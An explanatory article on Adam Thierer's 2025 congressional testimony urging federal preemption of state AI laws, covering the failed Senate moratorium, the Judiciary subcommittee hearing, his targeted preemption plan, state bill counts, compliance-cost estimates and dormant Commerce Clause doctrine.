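# Adam Thierer's 2025 testimony to Congress on overriding state AI laws ("AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?")

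## What was Congress deciding when Thierer testified?

On 18 September 2025, Adam Thierer testified before the US House Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Courts, Intellectual Property, Artificial Intelligence, and the Internet about who should make the rules for AI. Thierer is a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. In his written statement, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* (2025), he asked Congress to "act promptly to formulate a clear national policy framework" for AI. He wrote that Congress could do this by either temporarily pausing state AI regulation or overriding particular kinds of state AI law.

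Eleven weeks before the hearing, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to reject a pause on state AI laws. Thierer had supported the pause, and much of the hearing was about what, if anything, should replace it.

### The legal terms

Under the Constitution's supremacy clause, federal law overrides, or "preempts," state law where the two conflict. Congress can preempt state laws expressly, by stating in a statute which ones it overrides, and courts also find preemption where a state law conflicts with a federal one. Congress doesn't have to override every state law on a subject. Under floor preemption, it sets a minimum standard that overrides weaker state laws but leaves more protective ones in force. It can also add a savings clause, which lists the state laws that stay in force.

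A moratorium bars states from making or enforcing certain laws for a fixed number of years. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank that opposed the 2025 proposal, says that preemption replaces state statutes with federal ones, while a moratorium suspends state authority without requiring any federal standard in its place. In practice the two overlap, since a federal ban on enforcing state law is itself a kind of preemption. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat who led the opposition in the Senate, described the moratorium as preemption in her *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*.

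Both sides also relied on the idea of generally applicable law, which covers everyone regardless of the technology they use. A state fraud statute, for example, applies to fraud committed with a chatbot or a telephone. Common law is the rules that judges have built up case by case, including the negligence and product liability rules under which injured people sue. Thierer counts common law among the generally applicable laws that a moratorium would spare, but his opponents doubted that it would survive a broadly worded ban.

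Under a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause, courts can strike down a state law that discriminates against trade between states or unduly burdens it, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject.

### The moratorium of 2025

Since the spring of 2024, Thierer had been asking for a "learning period", a fixed time in which lawmakers hold off on new AI rules while the technology and its market develop. R Street published his paper "Getting AI Policy Right Through a Learning Period Moratorium" on 29 May of that year, and six days later he took the proposal to Congress's Joint Economic Committee in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance* (2024).

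A year later, on 13 May 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a version of the idea, a ten-year moratorium, as part of the Republican budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The text, reproduced in the Consumer Choice Center's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules*, barred states and their subdivisions from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had "entered into interstate commerce". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) describes narrow exceptions for measures that promote innovation, federal and generally applicable laws, and certain criminal provisions.

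Thierer testified in favour of the moratorium on 21 May, to a subcommittee of the same Energy and Commerce Committee. *Testimony, Hearing on "AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership"* (2025) described American AI companies as squeezed by the "Brussels Effect" and the "Sacramento Effect". The first is the tendency of European Union rules to shape what companies do outside Europe. Thierer used the second, named after California's capital, to mean excessive mandates from states and localities. He counted more than 1,000 AI-related bills introduced in under five months, and asked his audience to imagine an entrepreneur in a dorm room facing hundreds of different definitions and compliance duties. He argued that existing law could already deal with harm from AI.

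Thierer also offered two precedents for a moratorium. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped states and localities from imposing "multiple and discriminatory taxes" on electronic commerce and internet access, and Congress made it permanent in 2016. The Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004 protected the new human spaceflight industry from early regulation. The tax law is the closer precedent because it restrained the states without substituting a federal tax. But it covered only a few kinds of tax, while the AI moratorium covered nearly every rule written specifically for AI. The spaceflight law restrained federal safety regulators, so it is a weak precedent for displacing state law. At the September hearing, Representative Jamie Raskin of Maryland, the Judiciary Committee's senior Democrat, asked whether Congress had ever overridden state law while it was still considering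 a subject. The law professor Neil Richards replied that he could not think of a case. The 1998 act is a partial example, limited to taxes.

The House passed the whole package on 22 May by 215 votes to 214 (Sullivan, 2025, *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause*).

Republicans were moving the package through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The Senate's Byrd Rule keeps provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget out of such bills, so Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium to federal funding. Under his text of 5 June, a state that wanted federal broadband funds could not enforce its AI laws for ten years. The Senate parliamentarian accepted this version, according to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington.

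Cruz and Cantwell disputed how much money was at stake. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Cruz first applied the condition to the $42 billion broadband programme and later narrowed it to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. Cantwell objected on 25 June that the new language still held the full $42 billion hostage, according to her office's account in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

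By then opposition extended well beyond Democrats. Forty state attorneys general opposed the proposal, as did legislators from all fifty states. On 27 June seventeen Republican governors (2025) wrote to the leaders of both chambers, praising the rest of the bill but asking them to remove the moratorium. The signatories included Sarah Sanders of Arkansas, Brian Kemp of Georgia, Spencer Cox of Utah and Bill Lee of Tennessee. They pointed to laws their states had already passed, such as Arkansas's ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people and Utah's requirement that companies disclose when a customer is dealing with an AI. They wrote that the moratorium would hold up such protections for ten years while the country waited on "some as-yet-unwritten regulations to come from Congress".

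The governors overstated the provision's reach when they wrote that it would strip states of the right to regulate AI "in any way", since it had an exception for generally applicable law. But their main complaint did not depend on that claim. They wanted to keep laws written specifically for AI, which the moratorium was meant to stop.

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had a law of this kind to defend, her state's ELVIS Act, which protects recording artists against imitation of their voices. On Sunday 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the pause from ten years to five and exempted several kinds of state law, including those on child online safety, child sexual abuse material, deceptive practices and a person's rights in their name and likeness. These laws were exempt only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

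Mackenzie Arnold and Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, criticized that phrase the same evening. In *The AI Moratorium* (2025), they argued that the compromise would probably fail to protect the laws Blackburn cared about. They reasoned that because the ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI, nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies, and a court could easily find that disproportionate. They expected a lot of litigation whichever reading prevailed.

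Thierer disagreed in the R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*. He thought the named exemptions only clarified what the earlier text already meant, and he dismissed concerns about loopholes. He predicted instead that states would stretch the exception for generally applicable law to cover AI rules under other names. He called five years "still a good start" but acknowledged that many questions about enforcement remained open. Arnold and Bullock have the stronger case on the wording because they analyzed the clause, while Thierer mostly predicted how states would behave.

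Blackburn withdrew from the deal after about a day, saying that the provision "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (Axios, 2025). She joined Cantwell in an amendment to strike the section, which the Senate adopted 99 to 1 on 1 July during a 27-hour voting session, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting no. President Trump signed the package, without the moratorium, on 4 July.

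The Senate was more divided than the tally implies. Only one senator voted against the amendment, so Cruz must have voted to remove his own provision, which suggests that supporters saw no point in a losing fight once the deal had collapsed. Blackburn did not oppose federal preemption as such, but she wanted the federal rules first. In the statement announcing her withdrawal, she said that Congress could not block the states until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act" and an online privacy framework.

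Supporters did not give up. Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he still hoped to "have state preemption in the end". In July the White House published its AI Action Plan, which proposed to withhold federal funds from states whose AI rules it judged burdensome. Outside budget reconciliation, however, a new bill would need 60 votes in the Senate, including some from Democrats.

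### The hearing

Darrell Issa, the California Republican who chaired the subcommittee, opened the session by saying that it would be perhaps "the last in a long series of AI hearings" before the committee debated, amended and voted on several bills. He asked members to keep their questions to legislation already introduced or likely to come. According to the official transcript, the House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), he called for the light touch that Congress had taken with the internet in the 1990s and warned of a "patchwork of conflicting State laws", the critics' usual term for differing state rules that a company must follow all at once.

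Four witnesses testified. Thierer asked for a national framework that would override state rules on how companies build AI. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, took a similar position on constitutional grounds. He argued that only the federal government should govern the training of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, while states could regulate how people use AI within their borders. David Bray of the Stimson Center, a foreign policy think tank, preferred updating existing laws, such as the Privacy Act of 1974 and the health privacy law HIPAA, sector by sector to passing sweeping new AI rules. Richards, who teaches at Washington University in St. Louis, called broad preemption reckless.

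Thierer and Frazier had written together in favour of preemption that May, and in June they published *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025), which answers questions about the House text. The panel was less divided than the opening statements suggested. StateScoop's *AI laws could stifle innovation, but broad preemption would be 'reckless'* reported that all four witnesses agreed to some degree on the need for a federal framework, and the transcript supports this. Richards told Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, that he did not oppose all preemption and would welcome "a reasonable Federal AI statute". StateScoop inaccurately described Frazier as simply against state AI laws, since he said more than once that states had a proper role in regulating how AI is used.

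The subcommittee chose the word "Californication", and Thierer used it in his prepared statement only to give the hearing's name. The joke was awkward because seven of the eighteen members who attended, including Issa, represented California. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat whose district lies in Silicon Valley, said that she took "a little bit of exception" to it. She pointed out that California had the fourth largest economy in the world and 32 of the top 50 AI companies, so "we must be doing something right". Issa replied that both halves of the title paid tribute to the state as the home of innovation. That was hard to reconcile with his opening remarks, in which he had also called California "the new bastion of regulation".

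Lofgren had criticised an earlier AI safety bill in her own state, California, for overreaching on national security, and she agreed with Thierer that the European approach was wrong. But she rejected preemption "while we have nothing put together now", and Issa conceded that preempting without a solution "would not be well received".

Lieu, who had co-chaired a bipartisan House task force on AI, then told Thierer that the moratorium had failed and that it was clear "we are not going to preempt with nothing". He asked Thierer which areas Congress should regulate.

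## What did Thierer ask Congress to do, and why?

Thierer answered Lieu by naming two federal bodies that could do more, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which works on the testing and security of AI models. He suggested that Congress borrow ideas from bills in California, New York and other states. He cited the Take It Down Act, a 2025 federal law against publishing intimate images without consent, as evidence that Congress could still pass narrow rules. According to the House Judiciary Committee's transcript, he then said, "We do need to have some preemption," and referred Lieu to his written testimony for the details.

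### Why he wanted a national framework

Thierer argues that AI companies serve one national market. He writes that AI systems have strong economies of scale and network effects, so they become more effective and valuable as more people use them. Differing state rules would reduce that advantage by making it harder to share data, gain users and connect systems.

Frazier told the subcommittee that this matters most for frontier models because a developer trains one model for the whole country. A farmer can build different pens for pigs to satisfy Californians, he said, but training a second frontier model to suit one state would be a billion-dollar undertaking.

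Thierer says the strictest large state ends up setting the rules for the whole country because companies build one product for everybody. "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation," he writes. Defenders of state regulation often quote Justice Louis Brandeis, who in 1932 described the states as laboratories for new policies. Thierer replies that states can't play that role when one or two large states impose their standard on the rest. He cites a 1997 article by the law professor Dan Burk, who similarly argued that no state could try lighter internet regulation if online services everywhere followed the strictest rule.

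Thierer also complains of a patchwork of state laws, which is a different problem from California setting the rules for everyone. If every company follows California, the country has a single standard, and the objection is that only Californians voted for the people who wrote it. Lieu described a patchwork in which one state requires no testing of a model, another requires tests in 27 areas and another in 35. Richards, the witness most opposed to broad preemption, agreed that this would be "very challenging" for a company. Raskin didn't think differing rules were a problem in themselves. He told the panel he was "a quilt person" and that federalism is a patchwork.

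Thierer objects that the state rules copy the European Union's. He calls the European model "regulate-first" and the American one "try-first". Regulate-first policy relies on ex ante rules, which require a company to deal with possible harms before anyone has suffered them. Thierer compares this to treating entrepreneurs as "guilty until proven innocent" and blames it for the weakness of Europe's technology industry. Try-first policy relies on ex post rules, which let a company release a product and hold it responsible if the product does harm. The R Street Institute's summary of his appearance, *Testimony in Review*, says companies face the "worst of both worlds", with European-style rules that also differ from state to state.

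Thierer expects the cost to fall hardest on small companies, or "Little Tech", which can't easily pay for lawyers and compliance staff. He quotes Jennifer Pahlka, who writes about government technology, as saying that "paperwork favors the powerful". Citing Engine, a group that represents startups, Frazier said a company with about $55,000 a month in revenue and operating expenses might pay $6,000 in outside legal fees to change its privacy policy.

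This argument fits some of the laws Thierer wants to override better than others. A startup that sells hiring software might well struggle to pay for a bias audit. But laws on frontier models usually apply only above a high threshold of computing power, which small companies don't reach.

Thierer also thinks fragmentation would help China. He writes that the United States needs strong computing capabilities for what some call an "AI Cold War", and that allowing a patchwork would be like "shooting ourselves in the foot". State laws can slow American developers but don't bind developers in China. Frazier made a related argument about defence. He said that AI has made it easier to create biological weapons, and that the effort to protect against them "will flounder with second rate AI".

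Finally, Thierer argues that preventing all this is Congress's job. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and he says the founders wanted Congress to use that power to remove barriers that states put up. He doesn't want Congress to wait for courts to strike down state laws under the dormant Commerce Clause.

Congress can override a state law that a judge would uphold, as long as the subject falls within its power over commerce. Thierer therefore only has to persuade Congress that national rules would be better policy, not that any state has violated the Constitution. He cites telecommunications and internet tax laws from the 1990s as precedents.

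Thierer quoted three Democratic governors to show that concern about differing state AI rules was bipartisan. Jared Polis of Colorado signed a broad AI law despite doubts about it and later endorsed a federal moratorium. Ned Lamont of Connecticut worried about "a patchwork quilt of regulations", and Kathy Hochul of New York said that differing state rules were no "model for inspiring innovation". Polis's support helps Thierer's case most, because the remarks by Lamont and Hochul criticize differing rules without asking Congress to override them.

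### A second moratorium or targeted preemption

Thierer didn't say whether he preferred a second moratorium or targeted preemption, which would override only particular kinds of state law. He didn't propose a length or wording for the moratorium, and nearly all the detail in his statement is about targeted preemption.

Thierer wants Congress to target state laws that place an "undue burden" on interstate commerce in AI or undermine other national interests. Critics had objected to similar wording in the compromise between Blackburn and Cruz. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, later objected to a White House proposal because "undue burden" has no established meaning in federal preemption law. Judges use the idea in dormant Commerce Clause cases, but they apply it case by case. If Congress simply wrote the phrase into a law, courts would have to decide which state laws it overrides,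 and Thierer didn't want to wait for the courts. His list of specific state laws to override avoids much of this problem.

### State rules on frontier models

Thierer first asks Congress to expressly preempt state regulations "related to AI frontier labs and models". He argues that such rules harm the country more than they benefit any one state, because their effects extend beyond state borders and hold back systems the country needs to compete.

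Thierer also says that state officials lack the technical expertise to regulate AI and can't see the classified national security intelligence that federal officials can. For example, a state regulator judging whether a model could help terrorists build a weapon might not know what intelligence agencies had learned about the threat. This is a good reason to have federal officials evaluate dangerous capabilities, but a weaker reason to stop states from making companies publish their safety procedures, since states don't need secret information to require that.

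Thierer wants NIST and CAISI to "oversee frontier model safety and security issues", and he says Congress can give them more authority and money to do it. When Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, asked him about this at the hearing, he stressed that CAISI had support from both parties. The Biden administration had created it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration had kept it under a new name.

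Thierer didn't say what this oversight would involve. NIST's AI standards are voluntary, and his statement doesn't specify whether the agency should be able to order a company to fix a model or delay its release. Lofgren questioned whether NIST could take on more work at all, saying that "the DOGE people", the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had "eviscerated" it.

### State rules on bias

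Thierer also wants Congress to override state laws that try to prevent discrimination by regulating how companies develop AI. The methods he names are algorithmic impact assessments, which are written reviews of the harm an automated system might cause, such as discrimination, and AI audits, which examine a system for problems such as unequal results for different groups. He says that if any government requires such checks in advance, it should be the federal government, and existing federal civil rights standards should apply. States could still punish harmful uses of AI within their borders after the fact.

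From this, Thierer draws a broader distinction between rules for development, which cover how companies build and test AI systems, and rules for use, which cover what people and firms do with them. He calls the distinction "a useful way" to divide federal and state responsibilities, with development going mainly to Congress and use to the states. But he says Congress might leave some areas of development open to the states.

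Frazier divided federal and state authority in the same way but gave the states more freedom within their share. He was happy to let them write new rules for AI in schools or health care. Thierer relied mostly on state laws that already apply to everyone, but would also let states write AI-specific rules on a few subjects.

Thierer's distinction between regulating AI's development and regulating its use can conflict with his preference for acting after harm rather than before it. A law that makes employers check hiring software before using it, for example, regulates use but acts before any harm occurs. He doesn't say in his statement which principle should take priority in such cases.

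At the end of the hearing, Issa asked whether the federal government had to set the standards for what goes into AI systems. Thierer agreed, and said nobody would suggest having "50 FDAs for food and drug standards" or fifty aviation authorities that made planes change at every state line. The comparison supports uniform national rules, but both of its examples involve the kind of advance approval that Thierer opposes for AI. The Food and Drug Administration approves new drugs before companies can sell them, and the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs before airlines can fly them.

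### A working group for everything else

For matters that Congress leaves open, Thierer proposes a standing working group on federal and state AI policy, led by NIST and CAISI. It would hold workshops, consult outside groups and develop common standards and definitions.

Thierer thinks shared definitions are needed even if Congress can't agree on what to preempt. State bills regulate "high risk" AI, or systems that are a "substantial factor" in making a "consequential decision". They also sort companies into categories such as developers, deployers, distributors and integrators. If every state defines these terms differently, a company has to work out how the law applies to it in each state. Software that ranks job applicants for a human recruiter might count as a substantial factor in one state but not in another. Some bills also differ in how they define AI itself.

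Common definitions would help companies without weakening public protections, so this part of the plan should be easier to accept than the rest. But Thierer gives the group no power to make states adopt them. His model is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023. He adds that the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department might investigate state AI laws that harm competition, which could lead to challenges under the dormant Commerce Clause.

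### What he left to the states and to Congress

Thierer argued that states would still have "plenty of room to act". He told Issa that states would keep their laws on civil rights, fraud, unfair and deceptive practices, competition and consumer protection under either a moratorium or targeted preemption. He also expected many lawsuits and said "we should throw the book at bad actors". His written statement quotes the Massachusetts attorney general's office, which announced in 2024 that the state's existing consumer protection, anti-discrimination and data security laws apply to AI.

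He also says local knowledge matters more for the use of AI in law enforcement, education and elections. He encourages states to set up "sandboxes", where companies try out new products under relaxed rules, and to pass laws like Montana's that protect a right to use computing resources.

Thierer says states would keep these roles whichever route Congress takes. But the moratorium the House passed in May 2025 had no specific exception for state AI rules on policing, schools or elections, so a second moratorium would need different wording to match his testimony.

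Thierer accepts that new "light-touch" federal rules may be necessary for AI safety, such as transparency requirements and "tailored liability rules", subject to a strict comparison of costs and benefits. He also says that some agencies may need more technical training or money, and that Congress should revisit the scope of preemption if new problems appear. But he says only that Congress "can" consider federal safety rules at the same time, and he doesn't make preemption depend on them. Congress could therefore override state law on frontier models as he asks without putting a binding federal rule in its place.

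### Five state laws under his plan

Thierer didn't go through individual state laws and say which would survive. The table applies the text of his targeted plan to five kinds of law, so its results are interpretations, not his own conclusions. He later answered further questions from Issa in writing, but the House Judiciary Committee's transcript only lists those answers and doesn't print them.

| State law | Likely result | Basis in Thierer's statement |
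|---|---|---|
| Safety disclosures by frontier developers | Congress would override it | He asks Congress to preempt state rules on frontier labs and models |
| Mandatory bias assessment for hiring software | Congress would override it, at least for developers | He names algorithmic impact assessments |
| Discrimination suit under existing law | The suit could go ahead | He leaves generally applicable law in force |
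| Limits on police use of AI | The limits would stand | He lists law enforcement as a subject for states |
| Child-safety rule for chatbots | Unclear | He refers state child-safety policies to the working group |

California enacted a frontier transparency law, SB 53, soon after the hearing. Representative Doris Matsui (2025), a California Democrat, cited Governor Gavin Newsom's 29 September signing message in a letter opposing preemption. Frazier had called SB 53 the "least bad" state bill on AI development that he had seen. He praised its disclosure requirements and whistleblower protection, though he wanted Congress to enact them instead. Thierer's wording would override the disclosure rules, however light they were. It might also override the whistleblower rules, because they were written for the staff of AI labs and are arguably "related to" those labs. A whistleblower law that covers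 employees in every industry would survive.

Thierer's plan clearly overrides a law that makes the company building hiring software carry out the assessment. If the law instead puts that duty on an employer that buys the software, it regulates use, which he generally leaves to the states. He dislikes ex ante rules, so he would probably want to override this version as well, but he doesn't settle the question in his testimony.

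The discrimination suit is the clearest case. A rejected applicant could sue under a state civil rights law that applies to all employers, whether a person or a program made the decision. In his statement, Thierer didn't propose shielding the software's developer from such a suit either. The White House asked for more protection for developers in its March 2026 framework for AI legislation. According to Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework to Govern AI* (2026), it wanted Congress to stop states from penalizing developers when other people use their systems unlawfully. Thierer welcomed the framework, and the R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* called it "a sensible basis for AI governance".

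A state could also limit how its police use AI, such as by requiring an officer to confirm a facial recognition match before making an arrest. It is less clear whether the state could require the software's developer to pass a bias audit before any police department bought the product, because Thierer treats law enforcement as a state matter but audits of AI development as a federal one.

The chatbot rule is the hardest to classify. Thierer suggests that the working group develop common standards for state child-safety policies, which implies that at least some of them would remain in force. But a state rule requiring companies to design chatbots that never encourage a child to self-harm would regulate development, and if the chatbot ran on a frontier model, Congress would arguably have overridden the rule already. A rule that only required companies to tell children they were talking to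 a machine would be more likely to survive, though it too might require a change to the product.

In June 2026, Thierer became more specific about the federal child-safety laws he opposed. Amid reports that the White House might trade preemption for a package of online safety bills, he and his colleague Josh Withrow urged Congress to refuse. In the R Street Institute's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills*, they argued that the bills would violate free speech and privacy. They also warned of "Swiss cheese" preemption, which would leave existing state AI rules in place and add new federal ones.

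## Do state AI laws burden the whole country as he said?

Thierer's case depends on how many state AI laws there are, how much they conflict and what they cost. In his written statement, he said more than 1,000 AI-related bills were pending nationally, including almost 50 in California and over 130 in New York.

### Bills and laws

The national figure was about right as a count of bills. MultiState, a company that tracks legislation, counted 1,136 AI bills introduced in state legislatures by late November 2025 (*2025 Enacted AI Laws*, 2025) and 1,208 over the full year (*2025 State of State AI Policy*). Its definition of an AI bill is broad enough to include study committees and self-driving cars.

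States had enacted only 136 of these bills, or 12 percent, by November. Of those laws, 110 put no mandate on private companies that build AI systems or use them in their business. Many of the new laws deal with deepfakes, and 19 apply only to government's own use of AI. The other 26 of the 136 impose duties on private companies, and MultiState classes only four of them as broad mandates on developers.

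Even those four laws differ in what they regulate. A Texas law bans using AI for purposes such as encouraging self-harm. California's AB 316 stops defendants from arguing in court that an AI system caused the harm by itself, and its AB 853 covers labelling of AI-generated content. Of the four, only California's SB 53 governs how companies manage the dangers of building frontier models.

Other counts vary with the definition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) found 210 bills that could affect private companies, and put 2.9 percent of bills in its category for frontier and foundation models. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) pointed to a stricter tracker, which covers only bills that apply to private companies across industries. It listed 56 bills, six of which had passed. In *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000+ AI state bills*, Steven Adler, a former safety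 researcher at OpenAI, reviewed the bills behind that figure. He judged that about 40 percent weren't really about AI, and doubted that more than 40 or so a year matter for frontier development.

The low pass rate doesn't show special restraint, since MultiState says fewer than 15 percent of state bills on any subject usually become law. Thierer's argument also doesn't depend on a thousand laws passing, because he says one or two large states can set the rules for everyone. The list of enacted laws fits that claim better than the bill count does. Three of the four broad developer laws came from California, as did eight of the 26 laws that impose duties on private companies.

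### Conflict between the laws

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said, "Fifty states [are] going in fifty different directions," but the Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* disputes this. Lieu's hypothetical example of states demanding different tests for one model reflected the same fear, and Richards granted the difficulty. The frontier laws that states have passed don't demand different tests for the same model.

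SB 53 lets developers choose their own safety methods but requires them to publish those methods, follow them and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does the same and copies much of SB 53's text (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026, *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*). Both laws apply their strictest rules to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Both also cover models that a company uses only internally. They mainly address catastrophic risk, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage.

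New York's bill was originally stricter and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Hochul, whom Thierer had quoted on the problems caused by differing state rules, negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law. Phillips-Robins and Singer think she probably expected less industry resistance to a law like California's. They conclude that the predicted flood of conflicting state rules for frontier AI hasn't arrived.

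Illinois legislators passed a third bill, SB 315, in 2026. It was awaiting the governor's signature when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the three.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
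| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Required |
| New whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |

A developer can obey all three laws by reporting within 72 hours and hiring an auditor, so the requirements accumulate but don't conflict. New York and California can also accept compliance with a federal standard in place of their own, which would reduce duplication if Congress or an agency wrote one.

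This convergence weakens Thierer's complaint about a patchwork but supports his complaint about large states. Frontier developers face something close to a single standard, and Californians wrote most of it. That standard may become stricter each time another state adds a requirement, as Illinois did with audits. New York's new AI office can add disclosure rules by regulation, so the two oldest laws could also diverge.

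Rules on particular products differ more. Utah lets companies offer mental health chatbots if they tell users that the chatbot isn't human and follow limits on advertising and data sharing. Illinois reserves therapy for licensed professionals, and Nevada bars AI from practising mental health care. A company offering the same mental health chatbot nationwide would have to change or withdraw it in some states. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) counted more than 1,500 bills in 45 states that year, and found that legislators were turning from broad frameworks to narrower rules on specific products. The group said inconsistency was the main problem for startups, more than any single rule.

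But these are largely rules on the use of AI, which Thierer would mostly leave to the states. His plan would override the state laws on frontier AI, which have become similar, and leave in place many of the laws that differ from state to state.

### What compliance costs

Thierer warned that state rules could prove "even more costly and confusing" than Europe's. He cited two essays by Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, another free-market think tank, but neither compares American costs with European ones.

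In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, Rinehart (2025) started with official estimates of compliance costs, then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to make their own estimates in the role of a company's compliance officer. One California rule required businesses to assess the privacy risks of handling personal data, which the state's economists expected to take 120 hours in the first year. At $56.40 an hour, that is $6,768 per business, or about $354 million if all 52,326 businesses under California's privacy law had to do it. Claude and Grok gave estimates of 400 to 580 hours, while ChatGPT's range of 90 to 250 hours included the official figure.

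Rinehart also compared estimates of the time needed to comply with a proposed federal reporting rule for developers of advanced AI. The official estimate was 333 hours per company, while ChatGPT estimated 280, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. He concluded that governments systematically underestimate compliance costs. The chatbots' estimates for costs after the first year were all higher than the official ones, but their first-year estimates were mixed, some higher and some lower. Rinehart had no company records to check the estimates against, and he called all of them "heroic".

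In his second essay, *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, Rinehart (2025) used four chatbots to estimate the cost of complying with AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions in areas such as hiring, housing and health care. Most estimates were between $2 million and $6 million per firm over ten years, but the full range was $620,000 to $8.3 million. He multiplied the costs by the chatbots' estimates of how many businesses the bill would cover, and got a total in the billions to low trillions of dollars even if only 5 percent of those businesses had to comply. He acknowledged that this total was sure to be too high. AB 1018 doesn't appear on MultiState's list of laws enacted in 2025.

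The essay's best evidence comes from public bodies that would have had to comply. The University of California's health system expected to spend $42 million at the start and about $24 million a year after that. California's water board warned that the definition of an automated decision system could cover Excel workbooks. Both examples support Thierer's objection to broad rules on automated decisions, but they don't show that laws on frontier AI are expensive.

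Rinehart's own figures suggest that frontier laws are cheap for the companies they cover. In City Journal's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), he used chatbots to estimate that the RAISE Act would take a developer 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At $200 an hour, the highest first-year estimate comes to $562,000, or about 0.1% of $500 million in revenue. His estimates were also for the stricter bill of June 2025, before Hochul's changes.

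Frazier's figures from Engine are for a small company changing its privacy policy, not complying with an AI law. The $6,000 fee is 11 percent of the company's monthly budget but less than 1 percent of its yearly budget. If a dozen states each required a separate revision, the total would be $72,000, though a lawyer could often handle several states at once.

Rinehart counted only direct compliance work, not products that companies might delay or abandon, so his method could understate the cost of a badly written law. Neither he nor Frazier subtracted the harm that a law might prevent or the cost of the federal rule that might replace it. A trade group for app developers told S&P Global that state laws could impose heavy costs on small businesses, but conceded that the full economic impact "remains uncertain".

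### The comparison with Europe

Thierer cited Europe as an example of where strict regulation leads. According to the House Judiciary Committee's transcript, he said that 18 of the world's 25 largest digital technology companies by market value were American and only two were European. The R Street Institute's later summary wrongly describes these as AI companies. He also said that the United States and Europe had been about even in the early 1990s, and that Europe had since committed "technological suicide" through regulation.

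The figures show that America leads, but not why. Europe also had less venture capital and a market split by language and national law. The EU's best-known digital law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in 2018, when Google, Amazon and Facebook were already dominant, so it can't explain how they got ahead. Earlier European rules may have played a part. Studies of what happened to companies after a particular law took effect would be better evidence. Frazier (2025) cited one in his written statement, a paper by Rebecca Janßen and colleagues on the innovative apps lost after the GDPR.

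Richards argued that regulation had helped American technology companies by making customers trust them. He credited the states with laws on data breaches, website privacy policies and facial recognition, and said that without state privacy and security laws "we would still be afraid to give our credit card numbers to Amazon". He also pointed out that defence contracts, intellectual property law and securities law had shaped Silicon Valley from the start.

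Richards's Amazon example is as untested as Thierer's account of Europe. Federal law had limited cardholders' losses from fraud since the 1970s, so shoppers had another reason to feel safe. But Richards did show that America's technology industry grew while states were regulating it. Thierer credits that growth to the light regulation Congress chose in the 1990s, but that policy left states free to pass most of the laws on Richards's list.

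### What the Constitution allows

Thierer told Congress that state laws may be unconstitutional if their costs to interstate commerce "substantially outweigh" their benefits within the state. He was describing, without naming it, the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a 1970 Supreme Court case. Under *Pike*, if a law treats local and out-of-state businesses alike and serves a legitimate local purpose, a court upholds it unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

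That test is hard to meet, as pork producers found in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even if the farm was in another state. Most of the pork that Californians eat comes from other states, and the producers argued that California was in effect regulating farms there. All nine justices refused to adopt a rule that would strike down state laws simply for having large effects in other states.

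The producers also lost under *Pike*, five to four, but the five disagreed about why. Some thought judges had no way to weigh money against animal welfare, and some thought the producers hadn't shown a substantial burden. Most of the justices still accepted that a court could use the *Pike* test in other cases, which leaves room to challenge a state AI law.

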